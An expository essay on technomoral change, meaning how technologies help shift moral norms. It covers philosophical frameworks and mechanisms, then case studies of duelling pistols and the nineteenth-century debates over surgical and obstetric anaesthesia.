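# Technomoral change: how new technologies have reshaped moral values

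## What technomoral change is and why it matters for settling values in advance

Offering a guest a cigarette was once ordinary good manners in the Netherlands. In *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change*, Swierstra (2013) recalls the custom from youth and says that a host who did the same now would shock people, because everyone knows the harm smoking does. That knowledge came partly from X-rays that showed tumours in the lungs and computers that found the statistical link between smoking and cancer.

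Philosophers use the term technomoral change for change in moral beliefs, norms or practices to which a technology contributes, usually alongside other causes. "Technology" here mainly means material things that people make as means to their ends, the working definition in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (Danaher and Sætra, 2023). "Moral" covers both what people think they must or may do and what they think is worth having in a life.

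Technomoral change is a change in moral standards brought about by new technology. It differs from the more familiar practice of judging a technology by existing standards, as when a regulator asks whether a drug is safe. Public debate tends to miss this kind of change. Promoters of a new device argue that it will serve existing values, and opponents argue that it threatens them. As Swierstra observes, both sides judge the device by current morality and assume that morality will stay the same.

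### Three levels at which morals can change

*Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change* (Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel, 2022) distinguishes general values, such as privacy and reproductive autonomy, from mid-level principles, such as a right of access to contraception, and from particular judgments. People make particular judgments in concrete situations, for example about whether to start taking the pill, or whether to think less of a neighbour who has sex outside marriage.

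A change can stay low on this ladder. People came to judge one gesture differently, and with it a rule about what a good host puts on the table. Hosts still value hospitality, and people already cared about their guests' health before the age of X-rays.

In *Exploring Techno-Moral Change*, Swierstra, Stemerding and Boenink (2009) use similar levels of abstraction to guess which parts of a morality will last. Their example is autonomy. The general principle has passed from the politics of fifteenth-century Italian city-states through Kant's moral philosophy to modern medicine. The rule that patients must give informed consent is a more specific version of it, and views on whether a doctor should ask a ten-year-old for consent change much more easily. They compare this to the view from a speeding train, where the foreground rushes past and the horizon hardly moves. They admit there are exceptions.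 Belief in a natural hierarchy between men and women was as old and respected as any principle, but it lost much of its force within a few decades.

Settling a society's general values early would resolve rather little by itself, even though those values change the slowest. The same chapter describes an imaginary pill that lets people eat whatever they like without gaining weight. Critics say that the pill replaces self-command with dependence on medicine, and defenders say that adults may choose how to control their own bodies. Both sides appeal to autonomy, so an earlier agreement to respect it would not have resolved their dispute. In the chapter's scenario, people continue to value autonomy, justice and the duty not to harm, but they come to interpret each in a way that favours the pill.

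Values also seldom disappear completely. Swierstra pictures morality as a field of forces, in which rival values pull on people with different strengths. A technology can change how strongly a value pulls or how many people feel it, and such a shift is usually what people mean when they say a society changed its values. Forty years after the contraceptive pill arrived, many Dutch people still lived by the sexual morals of the 1950s, while others had dropped those morals well before the pill.

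### What the claim leaves open

Technomoral change is change in social morality, meaning what a society in fact treats as right, wrong and valuable. Danaher and Sætra contrast this with ideal morality, meaning what truly is right and good, and leave open whether ideal morality ever changes. With this distinction, a historian can report that a society once approved of slavery without granting that slavery was ever right. This answers Kant, who in Swierstra's account thought moral change impossible because people could then rightly condemn someone today for doing what had been a duty yesterday. People's duties can also change even if moral truth is fixed. Someone who cannot swim has no duty to jump in after a drowning stranger, but may acquire one by learning to swim, while the principle about rescue stays the same.

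Whether a given change was an improvement is a separate question. In *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs*, Hopster, Arora and colleagues (2022) examine four episodes of radical moral change but decline to judge whether any was for the better. Lane (2025), in *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Moral Progress, and Rule Following*, thinks a theory of such change must at least allow for these judgments, and gives the gay rights movement as an example of moral progress rather than mere change. *Defining socially disruptive technologies and reframing the ethical challenges they pose* (Anderson, Hopster and Lundgren, 2026) argues that the burdens of disruption count against a technology even if it eventually contributes to moral progress.

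People who look back on a technomoral change and approve of it are using standards that the change helped shape. Their grandparents might have been appalled, but they held standards shaped partly by older technologies. Both later approval and earlier disapproval are therefore weak evidence of whether the change was good.

The word "contributes" in the definition also matters because it avoids technological determinism, the view that a society's technology fixes its culture, norms, beliefs and behavior. The motto of the 1933 Chicago World's Fair, which Swierstra cites, expressed this view: "Science Finds – Industry Applies – Man Conforms". Hardly anyone who studies technomoral change accepts it. X-ray machines helped end the custom of offering cigarettes, but doctors, health campaigns and smoking laws also did much to end it. Hopster and colleagues list more modest roles for a technology.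 It may enable a change, help build the critical mass that carries a society past a tipping point, or trigger the change.

The direction of moral change depends on the values a society already holds. Swierstra, Stemerding and Boenink argue that the pill made it easier for Western women to claim sexual autonomy because autonomy was already a value they could appeal to. In a patriarchal society, the same pill could deepen women's subjection by making their bodies permanently available. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (2025) uses the term "conceptual mediation" for the way moral concepts such as reproductive autonomy determine the moral meaning of a technical change.

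If determinism were true, moral argument before deployment (the entry of a technology into ordinary use) would have no effect. On the weaker view, such argument can make a difference, but nobody can predict the moral outcome from the technology alone.

### Where the idea comes from

People have suspected that tools change them since at least Plato, whose Socrates warns that writing will ruin the memory and give esoteric knowledge to the masses. In *Social Change* (1922), the American sociologist William Ogburn argued more generally that material culture tends to change first, while laws, customs and beliefs adjust later. He called the interval cultural lag. Factory machinery had been maiming American workers for decades before the states passed compensation laws. The term "lag" suggests that we already know where morals should end up, an assumption that suits accident insurance much better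 than the ethics of sex or death.

Later philosophers examined more closely how artefacts affect the people around them. Langdon Winner claimed that artefacts can have politics. His best-known example is a set of low bridges on Long Island that supposedly kept buses, and so people without cars, away from the public beaches, though other scholars have since disputed the history. Don Ihde described four ways a technology mediates between humans and the world. People can use it as an extension of the body, interpret the world through it, treat it as something like another being, or stop noticing it because it has become part of the background. Peter-Paul Verbeek applied mediation to morality, giving technologies "an active, though not a final, role". Danaher and Sætra, who trace this lineage, find the core of Verbeek's thesis already in Winner's work.

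In the 2009 chapter and the 2013 article, Swierstra described how a settled moral code comes into question. The account starts from the American pragmatist John Dewey, who saw morality as mostly routine, which people follow, and should follow, without thinking. Something is already wrong with a person who carefully considers whether to kill an annoying colleague, even if they decide against it. Ethics, in this account, is the conscious reflection and argument that begin when routine fails because people flout a norm, two norms conflict, or the old norms give no usable answer to a new problem. Hillenbrink and Löhr, in *Do New Technologies Change Our Moral Norms?*, give examples of the last kind of failure, including the mechanical ventilator, which challenged the concept of death, and gene editing, which challenges the concept of health.

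Swierstra calls routine morality "cold" and ethics "hot". A new technology heats up routine morality, and people argue about it. They may then adapt their norms to the technology, the technology to their norms, or both, until the result cools into a new routine.

If people examine a norm only once something has made it fail, then settling values before a technology arrives is difficult, because the failure that usually prompts them to examine the norm has not yet happened.

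Nickel and colleagues think this picture is incomplete, and one of their objections makes the difficulty less serious. Routines can change without controversy, as when someone moves from the country to the city and picks up new habits. A technology can also unsettle people before anyone uses it, as a chip for selecting children's characteristics could do as soon as it became possible. And sometimes a new practice develops alongside the old one without replacing it, as when the augmented-reality glasses Google Glass gave rise to several parallel notions of privacy. Nickel and colleagues instead identify moral disruption by uncertainty, when people temporarily do not know which moral norms apply or how they apply. Since the prospect of a technology can produce that uncertainty, ethics can at least begin before the technology is used.

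Lane is less hopeful about what happens next. On Lane's account, people can reason together towards an answer only while they agree in most of their judgments, and disruption is the breakdown of that agreement. Inquiry then stalls in disputes over fundamentals. Lane also doubts that disruptions share an essence that would let a society anticipate them. If Lane is right, early reflection is more valuable, because later reflection may not work, but it is also harder to know what to reflect on.

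### Foresight and authority

Can a society settle its values by reflection before a transformative technology is in use? This question has two forms, which require different kinds of evidence.

One form of the question is whether people can work out beforehand what they will value afterwards. Danaher argues in *Axiological Futurism* that future values need systematic study, both for their own sake and as a complement to other inquiries into the future. Swierstra, Stemerding and Boenink agree that the attempt is worthwhile, but they argue that people's identities are so entangled with their present morals that imagining different ones is difficult, distasteful and sometimes frightening. One can use history to test this form of the question by comparing what people said before a technology spread with what they came to think once they lived with it.

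The other form concerns authority, or whether a verdict reached beforehand should bind people who live afterwards. Predicting the change accurately would not settle that. When the pill reached the Netherlands, religious authorities warned of female licentiousness. Swierstra grants that sexual morality did change, much as they had feared, but adds that most readers today do not regard the change as corruption. The clergy's fairly accurate prediction gave them no authority over later generations.

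Swierstra, Stemerding and Boenink describe two opposite mistakes about moral authority. Moral presentism favours current morals over later ones, ruling out that later people have learned something. Moral futurism defers to whatever comes next, as if people now could not see anything more clearly than their descendants. They argue that present judgments deserve consideration because, before a technology has spread, fewer interests and claims depend on it and the alternatives are still open, so people can judge it more freely. They liken this to John Rawls's original position, a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing what place they will have in it. The comparison is somewhat imperfect, because people deciding early about a technology know what they have invested in the old arrangements, whereas Rawls's choosers do not know what they stand to lose.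 They concede part of this when they grant that current technology also shapes current deliberation.

In *The normative significance of future moral revolutions*, Danaher and Hopster (2022) set out eight possible answers to what an expected moral revolution should mean for people now, and endorse none of them. The strength of each answer depends partly on assumptions about the nature of morality. Neutrality about moral truth, which works well enough for describing past change, is therefore harder to maintain here. If there is a truth about values, early reflection is an attempt to discover it, and later people would have reason to heed a sound discovery. If there is no such truth, reaching a verdict early looks more like legislating for later people, and it is far from obvious that one generation may set the next one's values.

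A proposal called the long reflection makes both forms of the question pressing. The philosophers Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), and William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), suggest that humanity should first make itself safe from catastrophe and then take time to work out its values before taking irreversible steps, such as remaking human nature or settling other star systems. An error about values made during this period could be corrected through more discussion, while an error built into an irreversible step could last as long as humanity does. But the plan relies on conclusions reached before the transforming steps to govern what comes after them. If people learn what they value partly by living with a technology, some of the evidence they need will be missing however long they wait.

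## The ways a technology can change a moral norm

A new technology may change what people value by letting them do something new, making an old choice easier, or showing them something that used to be hidden. Danaher and Sætra sort such routes into six mechanisms. Two affect how people make decisions, three affect how people relate to each other, and one affects how people perceive a situation. Danaher and Sætra do not claim that the list is complete or that any mechanism matters more than the rest.

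### Six mechanisms

Most obviously, a technology can change a moral norm by giving people new options. In the age of landlines, someone who went out was unavailable, but someone with a mobile phone can answer it and may have to explain why they didn't. The mechanical ventilator raised much harder questions by making it possible to keep a body breathing after the brain had stopped working.

A technology can also change how much effort, risk, shame or money an existing option involves. The standard example is the contraceptive pill, which made sex outside marriage less risky. Technology can make an option riskier too. A girl in a strict religious community could once break its rules among friends and expect nobody else to find out, but now any of them may be carrying a camera.

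The simplest relational mechanism is that people gain new relationships. People who befriend strangers on other continents, for example, have to work out whether it is acceptable to drop an online friend without a word. A technology may also lead people to expect more of each other in existing relationships. Once office workers could read email anywhere, colleagues began to expect prompt replies at all hours, and some countries have passed laws against this expectation. Finally, a technology can shift power. Until about 2000, American car buyers could not easily compare prices, and salespeople frequently lied to them. The sociologist Stephen Barley found that salespeople became more honest when buyers could check prices online and hang up on a pushy dealer.

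Through the perceptual mechanism, a technology changes a moral norm by giving people new information, images or metaphors. According to Verbeek, obstetric ultrasound let parents see the foetus for the first time and presented it as a separate being whose health doctors could check.

A single device can change moral norms in all six ways. For example, a smartphone lets its owner film a concert, makes it easier to stay in touch, and may lead the owner to think of the evening as material for a post.

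We can't predict from any of this which way a norm will move. The scan probably strengthened the belief of parents who already thought of the foetus as a child deserving protection. Other parents could come to see the foetus as a possible patient, whose diseases they might prevent by ending the pregnancy. The washing machine's effect on norms is also ambiguous. The economist Jeremy Greenwood credits household appliances with freeing women to consider careers, after which people began to expect women to have careers. Other scholars reply that people began to expect cleaner clothes, so women did more washing and stayed at home. Danaher and Sætra do not choose between these histories.

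Even when a technology simply makes something harder to get, people may come to value it less or more. If faked images make the truth harder to find, people may settle for reassurance instead, or they may prize the truth more because it is scarce. A taxonomy is therefore useful before a technology arrives as a checklist of questions, such as who will find things easier to do and who will gain power over whom, but it does not supply the answers.

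### Payoffs and niches

Hopster and colleagues instead start with large moral changes and ask what technology contributed to them. Like Danaher and Sætra, they consider the disadvantages of actions, which they describe in terms of payoffs. A payoff is anything a person values that an action may bring, including honour or the welfare of animals.

In a special case that has been called moral payoffs, people already think a practice is wrong, or at least not ideal, but believe that giving it up would require too great a sacrifice. A technology that reduces the sacrifice can then change the practice quickly. Developers of plant-based and cultured meat hope for a change of this kind. In a 2015 American survey, nearly a third of people held that animals should have the same rights as humans, yet meat consumption in North America and Europe has been rising since the 1960s. The philosopher Nigel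 Pleasants similarly argues that moral criticism of slavery became effective partly because wage labour offered a workable alternative.

In such cases people reflect on a practice first, and the technology then removes an obstacle to acting on that reflection. But the obstacle can also keep people from reflecting, because those who see no alternative to a practice tend to regard it as natural and may never ask whether it is wrong.

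Some norms spread without anyone arguing for them. Hopster and colleagues use the term "moral niche" for an environment, partly made by people, in which certain norms are more likely to survive than others. Their main example is plough farming, which favoured a division of labour with men in the fields and women at home. A norm that suits the niche helps people get by, and children learn it from adults. Institutions then form around the norm and make it harder to change. The people who adopt the tool may only be deciding how to plough, so there is little for them to debate in advance.

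Technology can also destabilise a norm that has lasted for centuries. The example that Hopster and colleagues work out most fully is the duel.

### From swords to pistols

Aristocratic men in early modern Europe fought duels to defend their honour after an insult or an accusation. From the reign of James I onwards, English writers, including Francis Bacon, argued that the duellist's honour was false and that true honour lay in virtue and Christianity. Gentlemen nevertheless went on duelling, and the practice died out in Britain only around the middle of the nineteenth century. In *The Honor Code* (2010), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah treats its end as a moral revolution and argues that duelling stopped being associated with honour partly because middle-class men had taken it up.

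Hopster and colleagues argue that the pistol also helped to end duelling by making it less exclusive, regardless of its effect on the risk of death. A sword duel required a sword and years of fencing lessons, which aristocrats usually had and other men usually did not. During the eighteenth century pistols replaced swords. They were easier for men outside the aristocracy to get, and a man could quickly learn to fire one, so businessmen and tradesmen could now fight duels. But aristocrats had valued the duel as a way of winning respect from their peers, which it could do only while it was exclusive. Once tradesmen duelled too, the practice lost its value for the elite, and then for middle-class men who had hoped to share in the elite's honour. Cartoons and the popular press made duellists look ridiculous.

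Duels became less deadly when pistols replaced swords. *The taming of the duel* (Shoemaker, 2002) examines surviving accounts of duels in and around London. More than a fifth of the men who fought with swords died. The risk with pistols was roughly a third of that, although the records probably exaggerate deaths in both periods, because a bloodless duel was less likely to be reported. Early pistols were inaccurate, but Shoemaker attributes most of the drop to the rules of duelling. Duellists considered it bad form to take careful aim or to practise beforehand, and they discouraged sights and rifled barrels. Most fired only once or twice. Each man brought a friend, called his second, who was supposed to settle the quarrel if possible. Duellists now proved themselves by standing still under fire rather than by beating their opponents.

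Shoemaker rejects the idea that middle-class duellists brought about this transformation or the end of the custom. The share of duellists from middle-class occupations grew between 1660–1724 and 1775–1800, but the vast majority were still noblemen, gentry or military officers. Shoemaker also finds no sign that the few merchants and bankers who fought much influenced how others fought. The pistol could not have started the change either, since sword duels were already becoming a little less deadly. Shoemaker's explanation is that gentlemen's culture changed: they became less tolerant of violence, came to think of honour more as a matter of conscience, and increasingly took their quarrels to the courts and the newspapers.

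In reply, Hopster and colleagues point to the growth in the middle-class share. That is a weak defence, but counting duellists doesn't quite settle the matter either. A few well-publicised duels between tradesmen might have been enough to embarrass the aristocracy, and Shoemaker's sample stops about half a century before the last English duels. Still, a second historian has come to doubt the theory. In *The Reformation of Space, Place and Mind*, Banks (2023) rejects the claim that middle-class imitators drove the elite away from duelling, and considers the opposite possibility, that the middle class opposed duelling and forced the elite to give it up. The safest conclusion is that pistols changed how men duelled and what they had to do to show courage. The further claim, that wider access made duelling less honourable, is plausible but unproven.

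The pistol may have helped duelling survive for a while. Shoemaker suggests that duelling flourished partly because it had become less deadly. According to Corfield's *Controlling Street Violence & Learning from the Demise of Duelling*, London's duels were most frequent between 1776 and 1800, at about 4.5 a year, by which time pistols had largely replaced swords. If Hopster and colleagues are also right, the pistol later helped to discredit duelling.

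Contemporaries argued about the choice of weapon. Supporters of the pistol said that it was fairer, because it gave no advantage to the stronger or more agile man, and that it spared duellists the deep, narrow wounds that surgeons found hard to treat. None of those Shoemaker quotes predicted that the pistol would end the duel's place in gentlemanly life. The moral case against duelling was complete long before the pistol became the usual weapon, but gentlemen took much longer to act on it.

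### How concepts carry a change or prevent one

Critics of duelling put much of their effort into changing what "honour" meant. As long as gentlemen understood honour as their standing among other gentlemen, a man who refused a challenge lost it, whatever the moral arguments. Understanding honour as a matter of virtue would allow him to refuse without losing it.

In *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink argue that Danaher and Sætra's taxonomy leaves out the role of concepts. They describe concepts as "second-order mediators" rather than a seventh mechanism, because concepts are involved in all six existing mechanisms. A technology first changes people's options, relationships or perceptions, and the concepts people use to describe that change then help determine its moral effect. For example, the ventilator created a new physical state, but doctors drew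 new rules from it only after classifying it as brain death.

How much of moral change depends on concepts is open to dispute, and the paper sets out three positions:

- The weak thesis is that concepts often mediate moral change but do not have to. Smartphone users may come to expect quick replies without anyone describing a quick reply as a duty.
- The moderate thesis is that moral change always involves applying a moral concept differently. On this view the expectation of quick replies becomes a moral matter only when people start to think that they have a duty to respond.
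- The strong thesis is that the concepts themselves must change, or new ones must appear. If people extend ownership to objects in a virtual world, they end up with a different concept of ownership, or with a new one such as digital ownership.

Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink find the moderate thesis plausible but do not fully defend any of the three. The choice between the weak and moderate theses depends partly on what counts as "moral". If a society's morality includes its practices as well as its stated norms, the weak thesis is safer, because a practice can shift before anyone puts the change into words. The choice also affects how people can debate a moral change in advance. On the moderate thesis, every such change shows up in how people use words like "duty" and "right", which gives them something definite to argue about, whereas the weak thesis allows for changes that do not show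 up this way.

Concepts can also keep a norm from changing. People often fit something new into a familiar category, and the old rules then apply to it. If only human beings can have moral rights, the arrival of an intelligent robot doesn't change who has them. The paper suggests that laws and political institutions may similarly help some changes and block others.

### Why some changes are quiet and others disruptive

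Some norms change almost unnoticed, while changes to others leave people distressed and arguing for years. In *The Structure of Moral Revolutions* (2019), Robert Baker explains the difference by who brings about the change and how deep it goes. In a moral revolution, dissidents set out to replace a community's moral paradigm, the standards of character and conduct that its members have made their own. Moral reform is also deliberate but leaves the paradigm in place, while moral drift happens without reformers.

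Nickel and colleagues think Baker gives the dissidents too much weight. Baker cites the campaign for women's public latrines in nineteenth-century Britain, which offended Victorian ideas of femininity, but the invention and spread of the flushing toilet also mattered. Baker also concentrates on conflict between groups and says little about confusion, even though Baker's model is Thomas Kuhn's account of scientific revolutions, in which scientists lose confidence in a theory because it keeps failing to solve their puzzles.

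Nickel and colleagues distinguish disruptive changes from quiet ones by whether they involve moral uncertainty. Public controversy alone does not make a change disruptive. When carmakers used software to cheat on emissions tests, people were outraged, but hardly anyone was unsure whether cheating was wrong. Sometimes people are uncertain because they lack a concept, a kind of disruption that Hopster (2023), in *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology*, calls a conceptual gap.

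Moral uncertainty is unpleasant, so people try to get rid of it. Nickel and colleagues follow Dewey in calling this effort inquiry. Someone draws on past experience and imagination to try out a new rule or a new description of the situation. The attempt succeeds if it settles the doubt and other people accept the new rule or description. Inquiry differs from ordinary controversy in that the participants could still come to agree. People who are defending fixed positions may keep fighting without any inquiry taking place.

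The home pregnancy test, which reached the market in the late 1970s, caused little public debate. Before it, a woman had to get medical confirmation of a pregnancy through a doctor. With the test she could find out at home, and many women decided what to do before they told anybody.

Home pregnancy tests alarmed doctors and laboratory staff early on. One practitioner wrote to the *American Journal of Public Health* in 1976 to call for laws limiting the use of "such potentially dangerous kits". The first kits were complicated, so the worry that women would misread the result had some basis. But the tests also raised the question of whether doctors should control this knowledge at all.

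Women could take the test in private but still had to buy it in public, and many health officials and women's magazines associated its users with promiscuity. Some women travelled to another town to buy one. Attitudes softened as the movement for reproductive rights gained ground, and people began to praise women who used the test for taking charge of their own bodies.

Nickel and colleagues call this uneven pattern "differential disruption". A technology raises different moral questions for different people, depending on whether they control it, have the skill to use it or have to make a decision because of it. This is the most useful part of their theory, because a society can ask in advance who will face a decision without a norm to guide them. By contrast, saying that a change was disruptive because people were uncertain explains little if disruption just means uncertainty.

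Their evidence is uneven. Much of it comes from recollections that the US National Institutes of Health collected decades later, and some of these show surprise more than moral doubt. One man remembered sniffing the test his wife had handed him because he didn't know what it was. The women who went to another town to avoid gossip, and the doctors who argued over who should run the test, are better evidence that norms were in question.

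In all three of their cases, which also include the pill and brain death, Nickel and colleagues find that moral uncertainty was first recorded only after the technology was introduced, sometimes several years after. The 1976 letter came unusually early, but it was about the reputation of manufacturers and laboratories. People who had used the test recalled the questions women faced, such as whom to tell and what to decide before telling anyone.

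## Anaesthesia: when pain became a choice

Before 1846, surgeons did not have to justify the pain they caused. James Young Simpson, a professor of midwifery at Edinburgh, wrote in *Anaesthesia, or the Employment of Chloroform and Ether in Surgery, Midwifery, Etc* (1849) that people had put up with the agony of surgery because they thought it necessary for saving life and "absolutely unavoidable". Anaesthesia gave surgeons a new option, which is the most obvious of the six mechanisms of technomoral change. Anyone who then operated on a conscious patient was choosing to let the patient suffer, and other people could ask why.

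Surgeons cared about their patients' pain even before anaesthesia made painless operations possible. William Cheselden, who removed bladder stones from more than two hundred patients at one London hospital in the eighteenth century, wrote that nobody "ever endured more anxiety and sickness before an operation" than he did.

### Why it took forty-six years

In 1800 the chemist Humphry Davy published experiments with nitrous oxide, or laughing gas. He had breathed three large doses while suffering from an inflamed gum, and the pain faded after the first four or five breaths. *Davy on the Use of Narcotic Vapors*, an 1847 reprint of the passage, includes his suggestion that the gas "may probably be used with advantage during surgical operations" that involve little bleeding. Nobody took up the suggestion. In October 1846 the dentist William Morton gave a patient ether at the Massachusetts General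 Hospital in Boston while the surgeon John C. Warren operated, and within months surgeons in Europe were using it too.

Part of the delay was technical. *The Long Fox Memorial Lecture* points out that nobody could buy nitrous oxide in portable cylinders until 1870, so a hospital would have had to make its own. But ether is a liquid anyone can pour on a sponge, and chemists had known of it since the sixteenth century. Simpson's *Edinburgh's Part in the History of Anæsthesia* notes that Michael Faraday in Britain and John Godman in America had shown, decades before Morton, that ether vapour affected people much as nitrous oxide did.

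Stephanie Snow's *Operations Without Pain* (2006) argues that people before the 1840s did think it important to relieve pain, although other historians have suggested otherwise. Doctors were giving more and more opium, first to the sick and dying and later to women in labour, and surgeons were looking for something stronger. In 1819 James Wardrop bled a young woman until she was barely conscious so that she would keep still while he removed a tumour from her head.

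Snow thinks the obstacle to anaesthesia was what doctors believed about the body. Davy thought feeling was bound up with life itself, so a gas that abolished feeling must be starting to kill. In 1824 the Shropshire surgeon Henry Hill Hickman made animals unconscious with carbon dioxide and amputated their limbs, and most of his profession ignored him. A letter to the *Lancet* compared the proposal to hanging or drowning a man before pulling his tooth. The physiologist Marshall Hall and others worked out only in the 1830s how a body could go on breathing without sensation or will.

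There is also a professional explanation. Medical students had watched animals die from breathing ether and nitrous oxide, which discouraged them from going further. Crawford Long, a country doctor in Georgia, operated on a few patients under ether before Morton did, but did not report it until others had the credit. Morton had a reason to publicise the method. He made false teeth, and many customers could not bear to have the rotten stumps removed first. He hoped to patent it and needed a respected hospital to vouch for it.

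Invention & Technology's *How Nobody Invented Anesthesia* concludes that what had been missing was a fresh view of an old problem, which anyone could have supplied. But Hickman had a fresh view in 1824 and did not succeed. Neither Long nor Morton, however, needed Marshall Hall's physiology, so Snow's account explains why leading doctors accepted ether so quickly better than it explains why a dentist introduced it to them.

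### Doctors defend pain

Once surgeons could prevent pain, some argued that it was useful. Simpson collected their statements from 1847. Bransby Cooper of Guy's Hospital in London believed that pain prepared injured tissue to repair itself. The French physiologist François Magendie told the Academy of Sciences in Paris that suffering was trivial. James Syme, a leading Edinburgh surgeon, wrote that the pain of even severe operations was often "nowise unbearable".

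Some of this reasoning was older than ether, so surgeons did not invent all of it to defend a habit. Snow cites a medical dictionary of 1820 that called pain a "voice of nature", and doctors of the time blistered and burned patients on the theory that a second irritation would help the first to heal. Before ether, surgeons had seldom needed to justify pain in this way. Farr (1980), in *Early opposition to obstetric anaesthesia*, finds that opponents mainly wanted to keep pain because they thought survival depended on it or because it helped with diagnosis. Their opposition lasted less than fifteen years.

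Simpson's general answer was that doctors had made similar objections to vaccination. Forty years earlier, one had described a vaccinated boy whose face was supposedly turning into a cow's. This argument is weaker than it looks, since people remember the critics of vaccination because vaccination worked, and tend to forget sound objections to treatments that failed.

The objection that anaesthetics killed people was much better founded. Chloroform, which Simpson introduced in 1847, worked faster and more reliably than ether, but some patients died under it. At a Philadelphia meeting in 1852, recorded in *Discussion on Anæsthesia*, one doctor argued that it was wrong to sacrifice one patient in 10,000 to spare the other 9,999 usually brief pain. He made an exception for a patient who might refuse a life-saving operation out of fear, but even there his main concern was to prevent a death.

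In *The calculus of suffering in nineteenth-century surgery*, Pernick (1983) describes the change that followed as a revolution. American doctors had learned to reject pain relief that carried any risk to life, but they came to accept some risk if it prevented enough suffering. How much risk surgeons accepted varied from place to place. According to Snow, Boston surgeons went back to ether partly because they feared being sued over a chloroform death, while London surgeons accepted the danger because chloroform worked so well.

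### Operating on someone who cannot object

Some doctors told Simpson that they had no right to suspend a patient's mind merely to spare the body. He replied that they had all done so hundreds of times with opium, and that most people give up consciousness every night for longer than they need to. In *Results of the Use of Chloroform in Nine Thousand Cases* (1851), the London surgeon Skey answered a related claim, that sensation is natural and man is born to suffer. He thought that people have sensations so that they can avoid harm, and that if relieving pain defied nature, it would be hard to say which pains a doctor would ever be allowed to treat.

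These replies don't address the worry about power. According to NYU's summary of *A Calculus of Suffering*, Pernick's book on nineteenth-century America, some critics considered anaesthesia an abuse of medical authority. Simpson's instructions show what they might have had in mind. Patients often pushed the chloroform handkerchief away just before they lost consciousness, and he told doctors to put it back and hold it there. He also described giving ether to a boy in a hospital bed. The boy was carried upstairs, where a surgeon cut off part of his foot before an audience, and he woke back in bed unaware that he had left it.

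Simpson told this as a story about kindness, because the boy had escaped the pain and the sight of the operating theatre. He does not mention whether anyone had asked the boy. A conscious patient could at least protest, and Snow quotes a London surgeon who complained that operations sometimes had to stop because the patient lost self-control. Ether took away the power to protest, and the comparison with sleep leaves this out, since surgeons do not normally operate on people who are just asleep.

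### Genesis and the Queen

In popular accounts, the Church was the main opponent of anaesthesia. Electric Scotland's *The Fight for Anaesthesia*, a chapter from a biography of Simpson, describes how he answered professional, moral and religious opponents in turn, and then how Queen Victoria took chloroform. The religious objection came from Genesis 3:16, where God tells Eve, "in sorrow thou shalt bring forth children".

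Simpson answered this objection in a pamphlet of December 1847. If people had to obey this curse literally, he argued, they had to obey the rest of the passage too. Farmers would have to stop pulling up thistles and using horses to plough, because God had condemned Adam to thorns and sweat. Doctors would have to stop saving lives, because God had also condemned Adam to return to dust.

Simpson then turned to the Hebrew. He took *etzebh*, the word translated as "sorrow", to mean toil. It occurs in six other places in the Old Testament and doesn't clearly mean bodily pain in any of them. When the prophets describe the agony of a woman giving birth, they use two other words. On this reading, chloroform did not interfere with the curse, because it removed the agony but left the muscular work of labour. He also noted that God put Adam into a deep sleep before taking out his rib.

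Simpson's argument from Hebrew is less secure than his argument from thistles, because the dictionary entry he quotes for the root of *etzebh* includes suffering as well as toil. His reading did have some support. *Doctor James Young Simpson, Rabbi Abraham De Sola* (Cohen, 1996) describes how the editors of a Canadian medical journal asked De Sola, the country's first rabbi, about the verse in 1849. He also concluded that the word meant toil.

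Farr calls the religious opposition to anaesthesia a myth created by historians. Simpson's own papers support Farr as far as the churches are concerned. Clergymen of several denominations wrote to approve of the pamphlet, and the prominent Scottish theologian Thomas Chalmers had needed persuading that anyone seriously held the religious objection. By July 1848 Simpson reported that he no longer met it in Edinburgh.

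Still, calling religious opposition a myth goes too far. Months before the pamphlet, a doctor named Pickford had quoted the verse against ether in an Edinburgh medical journal. One woman felt she had sinned by taking chloroform, and Simpson met the minister who had just reassured her. Simpson also quoted another minister who called the drug "a decoy of Satan". The casebook of Edinburgh's maternity hospital shows that doctors gave anaesthesia significantly more often in the eleven months after the pamphlet than in the eleven months before. But chloroform had arrived only about six weeks before the pamphlet and could account for much of the rise. The evidence suggests that some patients and doctors had religious scruples, but not that the churches campaigned against anaesthesia.

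In 1853 John Snow, a London doctor who specialised in anaesthesia, gave Queen Victoria chloroform during childbirth. Her example may have made the practice more respectable, but it came nearly five years after Simpson had declared the religious argument over in Edinburgh. Stephanie Snow gives much of the credit for the acceptance of anaesthesia to ordinary patients, who wanted it.

### Simpson and Meigs on the pain of labour

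Charles Meigs, a Philadelphia professor of midwifery, had more substantial objections. He called a labour pain "a most desirable, salutary, and conservative manifestation of life-force". When he used forceps, his best guide was the woman's answer when he asked whether it hurt. He also said that if he gave anaesthetics to a thousand women and killed one of them, he would wear sackcloth for the rest of his life.

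Simpson replied that Meigs had confused the contraction of the womb with the pain that came with it. Only the contraction delivered the child, and it continued under chloroform. He also found that Meigs had written of labour pains in an earlier book that "There is no name for them but Agony". Meigs's textbook explaining how to use forceps did not mention asking the woman whether it hurt. Simpson suspected that Meigs had thought of this rule only after anaesthesia arrived. If so, the rule was a justification for pain that nobody had needed until there was an alternative.

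Simpson was less convincing on the risk of death. He compared chloroform to the railway, arguing that trains occasionally killed passengers but nobody told Meigs to walk from Philadelphia to New York. The comparison shows that people accept small risks for comfort, but not that the risk of chloroform was small. Simpson thought his colleagues' fears were largely imaginary, although some of the deaths were real.

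Simpson also claimed that pain itself was dangerous. At a Dublin hospital, one mother in 320 died after a labour of up to two hours, compared with one in six after more than thirty-six hours. But a labour may last that long because of a complication that chloroform would not fix. Simpson's first paper had described six patients. *John Snow's Practice of Obstetric Anesthesia* notes that sceptical colleagues asked for proof that chloroform made childbirth safer.

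### Whose pain counted

One of Simpson's arguments against Meigs was that women in "some of the black tribes" gave birth with little pain. He concluded that civilisation had made labour severely painful, and that chloroform merely gave white women back the easier labour nature had intended. The premise was false, and other doctors could use it to decide that some patients did not need relief.

Pernick found that American surgeons chose whom to anaesthetise. They believed that women, richer people and white people felt more pain than men, the poor, Black people and Native Americans, and that the young felt more than the old. They also thought anaesthesia was more necessary for a major amputation than for a normal birth. Records from the Massachusetts General Hospital, where Morton had given his demonstration, show that surgeons acted on these beliefs.

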